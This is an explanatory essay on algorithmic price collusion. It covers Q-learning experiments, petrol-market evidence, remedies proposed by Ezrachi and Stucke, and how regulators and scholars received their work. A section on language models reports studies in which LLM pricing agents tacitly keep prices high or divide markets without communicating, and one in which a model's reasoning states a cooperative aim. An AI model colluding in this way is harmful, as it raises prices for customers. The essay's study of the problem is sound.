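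The main experiment on the Digital Eye scenario, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), simulated a market in which each seller used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. A Q-learning program keeps a running estimate of how profitable each available price will be in each situation. It usually picks the price with the best estimate, sometimes tries another, and updates its estimates from the profit it makes. Nobody told the programs to collude, and they could communicate only through their prices.

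The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. Ezrachi and Stucke, describing an earlier report of the work, say that two programs reached tacit collusion in more than 60% of cases, even with up to 100 prices to choose from. The resulting price was still below what a monopolist would charge.

High prices alone would not have proved collusion, because two badly trained programs might have become stuck at a high price. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price to the competitive level. The other program cut its price too, which made the first cut unprofitable, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Programs that had failed to learn how to compete would not be expected to respond this way. They found the same pattern with more than two sellers, with sellers that had different costs or demand, and under uncertainty.

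The economist Ai Deng, whom Ezrachi and Stucke cite, reported that the programs needed an average of 850,000 periods to learn. That takes a computer less than a minute, but a seller that changed its price every hour would need 97 years. Deng expected firms to train their programs in simulation first, where the firms might notice the collusion and even encourage it. A firm that did so could no longer say that it had not foreseen the result, and its case would look more like Predictable Agent than Digital Eye.

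Dorner reviewed this research and thought the simulated markets were too simple. They allowed researchers to use simple algorithms and avoid many problems that machine learning runs into elsewhere. In a real market, a program might mistake a change in demand for a rival's price cut and start a price war by accident. It would also have to make sense of other programs that were trying to predict what it would do. He considered it too early to change the law for self-learning algorithms, though perhaps not for shared pricing software.

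### Language models

Since then, as Fisher (2025) notes, researchers have moved on to pricing agents built from large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reviews an experiment whose authors saw two barriers to using Q-learning in practice. It often needs long training, and competitors may be able to exploit it. A language model is already trained when a seller starts using it and can follow instructions in ordinary words, so the 97-year calculation hardly applies to it.

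Researchers have also found signs of collusion between language models. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models in simulated markets with two and three sellers, mainly to see whether a model's written reasoning accurately describes how it sets prices. The model with the most accurate reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level in both kinds of market. The most collusive model's reasoning was less accurate overall, but it correctly described the model's aim of cooperating with the other sellers.

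This complicates the article's claim that Digital Eye involves no evidence of intent. A Q-learning program leaves only a table of numbers, but a language model may produce text that states a cooperative aim, and the firm's instructions to it are also in writing. It is unclear whether a court would attribute that aim to the firm. Even if it did, an intention to cooperate is not an agreement between firms.

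Language models can also coordinate on something other than price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment with simulated firms that sold several products and used language models with a lasting memory. The firms came to specialise in different products and divided the market between them without communicating directly. The article's Digital Eye program is barred from sharing out markets, but that ban would probably make no difference here, because there was no agreement to prohibit.

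According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), most of these experiments use identical or nearly identical agents in highly stylised markets. Real firms choose different models, write private instructions, update their software at different times and have different information. Ezrachi and Stucke agree that collusion would be easier between similar programs, but they expect firms to converge on the best available algorithm. If they are right, results from identical agents are a better guide to real markets. Their prediction may hold in some industries but not in others.

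### Evidence from real markets

The main field study is the 2024 paper on German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and three co-authors, which Ezrachi and Stucke cite for their theory of competing suppliers. Harrington (2026), in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, reads it as showing that a third party's pricing algorithm caused the higher prices. Unlike the earlier work on fuel-price disclosure, this study tests software, but it can't show what happened inside that software. The programs may have learned to collude, their designers may have built them to follow rivals, or competing stations may have used the same supplier. These possibilities fall into three of the article's categories, which the law treats differently.

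In a commercial trial in Denmark, the software company a2i Systems supplied a pricing algorithm to a chain of about 700 petrol stations that wanted to avoid price wars. Ezrachi and Stucke cite a *Wall Street Journal* report that stations using it averaged margins 5% higher than those in a control group. This result is even more open to interpretation, because it could reflect softer competition or a program that was better at raising prices when demand was strong.

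Harrington describes recent theoretical work that offers another explanation for high prices, one that does not require algorithms to discover collusion for themselves. In these models, an outside company designs one pricing algorithm to maximise its subscribers' combined profits, while making sure that each still wants to use it. A subscriber could leave and undercut the others, but it would lose a tool that adjusts prices to demand better than it could itself. The more demand varies, the more valuable the tool is, and the larger the markup the company can build into its recommendations.

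Harrington suggests detecting an agreement among subscribers by comparing their prices with the share of competitors that use the same company's algorithm. He predicts that prices will rise with that share if there is an agreement, and that average prices will not change if there isn't one. This test could help in a case about shared software, but it would be less reliable for self-learning algorithms. If those algorithms can collude tacitly, prices should also rise as more rivals adopt them, even without an agreement.

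## The remedies the article weighs, and who has cited it

A ban on agreements does little about programs that raise prices without any agreement. Ezrachi and Stucke therefore consider other measures a government might take and find a problem with each.

### Punishing a bad purpose

A court could ask why a firm designed its program as it did, instead of looking for an agreement. Ezrachi and Stucke take their model from a 2014 share-trading case, in which the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, penalised the high-frequency trading firm Athena Capital Research for manipulating share prices. Over six months, Athena's program made a burst of trades in the last two seconds of almost every trading day, which pushed Nasdaq closing prices in Athena's favour. Staff code-named the program "Gravy", described its effect on prices in emails as "owning the game",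 and kept a spreadsheet of the price movements that an early version had caused. Athena paid $1 million without admitting guilt.

Ezrachi and Stucke think a seller who left a similar email trail would probably be liable, but they expect firms to learn from Athena and write more careful emails. Even Athena had an innocent explanation, that its trades met unusually high demand from other traders, and Ezrachi and Stucke concede a court might have accepted it. Most sellers would have a better one, since pricing algorithms are meant to react to the market. In the Digital Eye category there is no bad purpose to find, although customers still pay the higher price.

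The comparison with Athena is also loose. Athena broke a rule against market manipulation, which one firm can break alone. Competition law has no general equivalent, and courts have read section 5 of the FTC Act narrowly. In *Algorithmic Collusion: Problems and Counter-Measures* (2017), a note for the OECD, Ezrachi and Stucke suggest treating algorithmic tacit collusion as a form of manipulation or unfair practice. But Athena distorted a price that other traders relied on, whereas a petrol station that charges $1.10 sets only its own price.

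### Data and mavericks

A government could make firms publish the data their algorithms use, so that customers know as much as rivals do. This would have helped when competitors privately swapped price lists. But pricing algorithms can work from data that anyone can buy, and customers may already be using it.

Firms could also program their algorithms to ignore public information that helps rivals but not customers. Ezrachi and Stucke cite a case about American oil companies that publicly announced changes to the discounts they gave their franchised petrol stations. The announcements were of little use to the stations, which could buy only from their own supplier, or to drivers, who cared only about the price at the pump. Executives at several companies admitted they had hoped competitors would see a discount end and restore their own prices.

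A program that has to ignore one figure may be able to infer it from others, and firms combine data sets partly to make such inferences. Ezrachi and Stucke conclude that blocking data would be hard without making the programs less efficient. The RealPage settlement avoids much of this problem because it restricts the use of competitors' private data.

Another approach is to help firms that disrupt coordination. A maverick firm could program its algorithm to value market share above profit, within limits, so that it kept cutting prices where an ordinary program would stop. But rivals' algorithms could learn to retaliate, even in a different market. If a small chain discounted in a new city, a larger rival could discount heavily in the chain's home city until the chain's algorithm learned that its price cuts in the new city were followed by losses at home.

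Ezrachi and Stucke also suggest that governments encourage consumer-owned cooperatives. A cooperative running the petrol station on the south side of the road could charge $1.10, like the station opposite, and later return seven cents a litre to its members, who would in effect pay the competitive price of $1.03. A rival's program would have no price cut to match, though the rival would soon notice that it was losing customers. Ezrachi and Stucke worry that poorly supervised managers would spend the money on salaries, perks or expansion instead.

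### Liability for a firm that knows

The law might hold a firm liable once it becomes aware that its program is tacitly colluding. Ezrachi and Stucke compare this to Britain's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, under which people can be liable for handling money they suspect is criminal property, even if they had no part in the original crime.

Ezrachi and Stucke doubt that a firm could know how much of its profit came from tacit collusion. Executives might suspect that some of it did, but the algorithm could also have raised profits by cutting costs, charging different customers different prices, or discounting at the right moments. It is also unclear what executives should do about the collusion. They might be unable to switch the program off without disrupting other parts of the business, or to enter prices by hand across many markets, and the prices they chose might still be too high.

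The British statute also presupposes a crime, and nobody has committed one in the Digital Eye category. A legislature would first have to make tacit collusion unlawful, which would revive Judge Posner's objection that courts would end up regulating prices.

Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took a stricter line in March 2017. She warned businesses that they would "be held responsible for what it does" if they used an automated pricing system, so they needed to know how it worked. In their OECD note, Ezrachi and Stucke welcome the principle of accountability but point out that the harm is difficult to measure. A customer who pays too much for a kettle may never find out, whereas the injury is obvious when a self-driving car hits someone.

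### Why a delay could punish the discounter

If fast matching removes the reason to discount, a government could slow it down by delaying all price changes. This would give a maverick some time as the only cheap seller. But it would also stop the other sellers from cutting their prices, and Ezrachi and Stucke expect them to complain that the government was preventing discounts.

Delaying only price rises would avoid that complaint but could make discounting riskier. In the kettle example, each seller earns $100 a day at the high price, $180 while undercutting the other and $60 once both have cut. If matching takes 12 hours and, without regulation, both sellers can return to the high price after one day, a discounter earns $90 in the first half of the day and $30 in the second. That total of $120 is $20 more than the seller would have earned by keeping the high price.

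If every seller has to wait 30 days before raising a price, the discounter still earns $90 in the first 12 hours, but then makes $60 a day for the remaining 29½ days, or $1,770. The total is $1,860, compared with $3,000 at the high price. The delay turns a gain of $20 into a loss of $1,140 and increases the head start needed to break even from eight hours to ten days.

Ezrachi and Stucke describe a harsher version, in which a dominant firm undercuts the maverick instead of just matching its price. The maverick cannot raise its price again, so it has to cut further. Its algorithm would probably predict this and not cut the price in the first place, in which case a rule meant to help discounters would deter them.

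The delay would bind the dominant firm too, so a deep cut would cost it a month of low profits. To make that threat believable, it would need large reserves or profits from other markets. Simple matching requires no such resolve. If a firm did cut its price, customers would get a month of cheap kettles. But the harm would come from cuts that no firm made, and an authority would find those very hard to detect.

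Much would depend on the rule's design. If sellers had to post price rises in advance but could withdraw them, they could use the waiting period to negotiate in public, much as the American airlines allegedly did with their first ticket dates.

In the OECD note, Ezrachi and Stucke cite Austria and Western Australia, where rules limit petrol stations from matching one another's prices more than once a day. They do not report how well the rules worked. David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos found petrol retailers coordinating through their prices in Perth, Western Australia's capital. The once-a-day rule evidently did not prevent coordination there, though margins might have been higher without it.

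### Inspection before or after

Under certain market conditions, a government could require firms to report their pricing algorithms in advance. Besides the cost, Ezrachi and Stucke see a practical difficulty in having officials supervise firms as they build programs meant to maximise profit but instructed to ignore rivals or respond irrationally to them.

The OECD note considers audits, in which an authority would run an algorithm in a test environment and predict its effects, roughly as it predicts those of a proposed merger. But a self-learning algorithm keeps changing after the audit, and a firm can easily give it a new goal. Inspectors may also be unable to find an anticompetitive purpose in a neural network, because it stores what it has learned across many connections.

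Inspectors would also need a baseline to compare the algorithm with. They could use its previous version or a market without computers, and the two comparisons might give very different answers. If each version makes prices only slightly easier to follow, none will look harmful compared with the one before.

Ezrachi and Stucke lean towards investigating a market once its prices seem to move together. Their example is the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which can open a market investigation, gather evidence and impose remedies on firms' conduct or on the structure of the market. It could make firms reveal how their algorithms work. This approach would burden only the markets under suspicion and would be less likely to discourage innovation elsewhere.

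A British market investigation can change how a market works without finding that anyone broke the law, which fits Ezrachi and Stucke's tentative view of liability. They suggest that a firm should not be liable in the Digital Eye category, and that liability in the Predictable Agent category should depend on clear evidence of intent.

Authorities have tried a milder measure, the sector inquiry. Ezrachi and Stucke report that the European Commission's inquiry into online shopping found that about half of retailers tracked competitors' prices, and 67% of those used software to do it. In a Portuguese survey, 37% of companies tracked prices with software, and 79% of these changed their own prices in response. These figures show that many firms can track one another's prices closely, but not whether prices rose as a result.

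The most drastic option is for a government to set prices by algorithm. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could gather the necessary knowledge, because it was scattered among millions of people. Ezrachi and Stucke wonder whether large data sets have weakened this objection. If firms can calculate the most profitable collusive price, perhaps a government could calculate the competitive one. But they doubt that a government would have the right incentives, and they fear that the regulated firms would gain influence over it and that collecting the necessary data would leave people little privacy.

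Ezrachi and Stucke reject doing nothing, because firms could exploit the gap in the law. They would rather add "checks and balances" than redefine agreement or intent, but they do not specify what those checks would be.

### Testing remedies in an incubator

The OECD note makes a more practical proposal, in which a competition authority would collect the pricing algorithms that firms in a market use and run them, with market data, in a simulation that Ezrachi and Stucke call a collusion incubator. The authority would adjust its own copies until they responded as the industry did. It could then slow down price changes, or add a new firm that gave more weight to immediate profit, and see whether the high price lasted. This would be a sensible way to test the argument about delays before imposing them on real sellers.

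Ezrachi and Stucke acknowledge that an incubator would miss long-term changes in the market and updates to the algorithms. It would also have to reproduce the industry's behaviour accurately, which may be the hardest part.

By 2020 Ezrachi and Stucke said that scholars had taken up the idea, and gave the experiments of Calvano and colleagues as an example. Those experiments help show when simple programs collude, but an authority would learn more about a particular industry by studying the algorithms its firms use.

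Ezrachi and Stucke's 2020 article also recommends a change to merger review that authorities could make under existing law. Authorities have worried about coordination mainly when a merger would reduce the number of competitors from three to two. Where pricing algorithms are common, Ezrachi and Stucke want them to look for the risk of coordination also when the number would fall from four to three, or even from five to four.

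In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, an advisory body, called for more sector inquiries and suggested letting consumer associations initiate them. It also considered presuming that prices were excessive once an authority had found that algorithms had been used to collude, and extending liability to the companies that design the algorithms. These last two ideas would help after a finding of illegal collusion, but they would not make tacit collusion illegal.

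### What authorities took from the article

A citation total would be a poor guide to the article's influence. Counts in online indexes change constantly and may or may not combine the 2015 working paper with the 2017 article, and many writers cite the book *Virtual Competition* (2016) for the same argument. In July 2017 the Kluwer Competition Law Blog attributed the growing debate about data and collusion largely to the book and Ezrachi and Stucke's "other writings". Individual citations are more useful because they show what people took from the article itself.

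The clearest official citation is in *Competition Law and Data*, which the French and German competition authorities published in May 2016, when only the working paper existed. According to the OECD note, they cited the working paper for the claim that firms may find it easier to reach a lasting high price if they can monitor and anticipate one another's prices. They wrote of a price that firms "can agree on", which fits a cartel at least as well as tacit collusion.

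In *Algorithms and Competition* (2019), the Bundeskartellamt and the Autorité de la concurrence were more sceptical about self-learning programs. Dorner reports that they questioned whether theory and simulations provided strong evidence that such programs would collude in real markets.

Ezrachi and Stucke discussed collusion and conscious parallelism in *Online Platforms and the EU Digital Single Market*, their written submission to a UK House of Lords inquiry. Ezrachi also appeared as a witness on 26 October 2015, according to the House of Lords' *Online platforms and the EU digital single market* (2015). In its final report, *Online Platforms and the Digital Single Market* (2016), the committee warned that advances in data collection and analysis could lead to new forms of collusion. The committee had heard the argument by then, but that does not mean it cited the article.

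The OECD invited Ezrachi and Stucke to contribute to its discussion of algorithms in June 2017. In its background paper, *Algorithms and Collusion*, the OECD asked whether authorities should revise the concepts of agreement and tacit collusion. Ezrachi and Stucke expect trouble in only some markets, but the OECD thought that algorithms, taken far enough, could make collusion stable "in virtually any market structure".

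American officials disagreed about how much needed to change. Terrell McSweeny, an FTC commissioner, said in a speech at Oxford in May 2017 that pricing algorithms would require changes in enforcement practices. In a speech dated a day later, Maureen Ohlhausen, the FTC's acting chair, proposed replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob isn't allowed to collect rivals' confidential pricing plans and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably isn't either. This test works well for Hub and Spoke, where Bob is the supplier, but is less helpful for Digital Eye, where each firm has its own algorithm and the algorithms don't communicate.

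By 2020, according to Ezrachi and Stucke, authorities or policymakers in seven countries, including Italy, Russia, Israel and Australia, had raised similar concerns. The British authority thought algorithms might be the "last piece of the puzzle" in markets already prone to coordination. The concern had spread, but it is unclear from this how much of it came from the article.

### What scholars took from it

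Dorner, a computer scientist, calls the article "seminal" and bases his own classification on its four categories. He merges Predictable Agent and Digital Eye because in both, algorithms come to collude without being instructed to. He also cites the article on the importance of market transparency and for its suggestion that Uber's algorithm could push fares towards the monopoly level.

Dorner has a much lower opinion of the evidence. In an appendix, he rates how strongly each work in the field supports the possibility of algorithmic collusion, and on what basis. He classes the article's support for all four categories as "informal reasoning", backed by real cases for Messenger and potential cases for Hub and Spoke. For the other two categories, he lists no cases and rates the support "quite weak positive". He adds that Ezrachi and Stucke present the Digital Eye scenario but hardly assess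 how likely it is.

That is a fair description of a law review article written before most of the experiments. Dorner is less fair to Ezrachi and Stucke's 2020 reply, which he says resembles a "motte-and-bailey fallacy", a retreat from a bold claim to a modest one. In his own table, Dorner lists similar products and easy switching between sellers as assumptions already in the Predictable Agent argument. Ezrachi and Stucke did become more careful, but they had not originally claimed that every market was at risk.

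Based on these ratings, Dorner proposes early action on shared algorithms. Authorities could keep records of each supplier's customers, limit how many competitors may use the same supplier, or stop large suppliers from charging fees based on their customers' profits. The state laws of 2025 also focus on shared pricing programs but use different methods.

### Mehra's earlier paper

Salil Mehra, a law professor at Temple University, raised the problem before Ezrachi and Stucke did, in *Antitrust and the Robo-Seller*, posted about a month before their working paper and published in the *Minnesota Law Review* in 2016. According to Dorner, Mehra argued that algorithms could punish price cuts faster than people could and would be less likely to mistake a fall in demand for a rival's discount. Mehra also saw that the legal idea of intent was hard to apply to a program, and discussed Uber.

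Speed, intent and Uber are also prominent in Ezrachi and Stucke's article. The two papers came only a month apart, so they were probably independent. The published version of Ezrachi and Stucke's article cites Mehra in a footnote on the growth of pricing algorithms. Ezrachi and Stucke say in the OECD note that they "first raised algorithmic tacit collusion in 2015", which correctly dates their own work but would be wrong as a claim to have been the first to raise it.

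Mehra therefore deserves credit for the earlier legal analysis, and Ezrachi and Stucke for the four categories, which Dorner borrowed. Dorner classes the support for the claims in both papers as informal reasoning.
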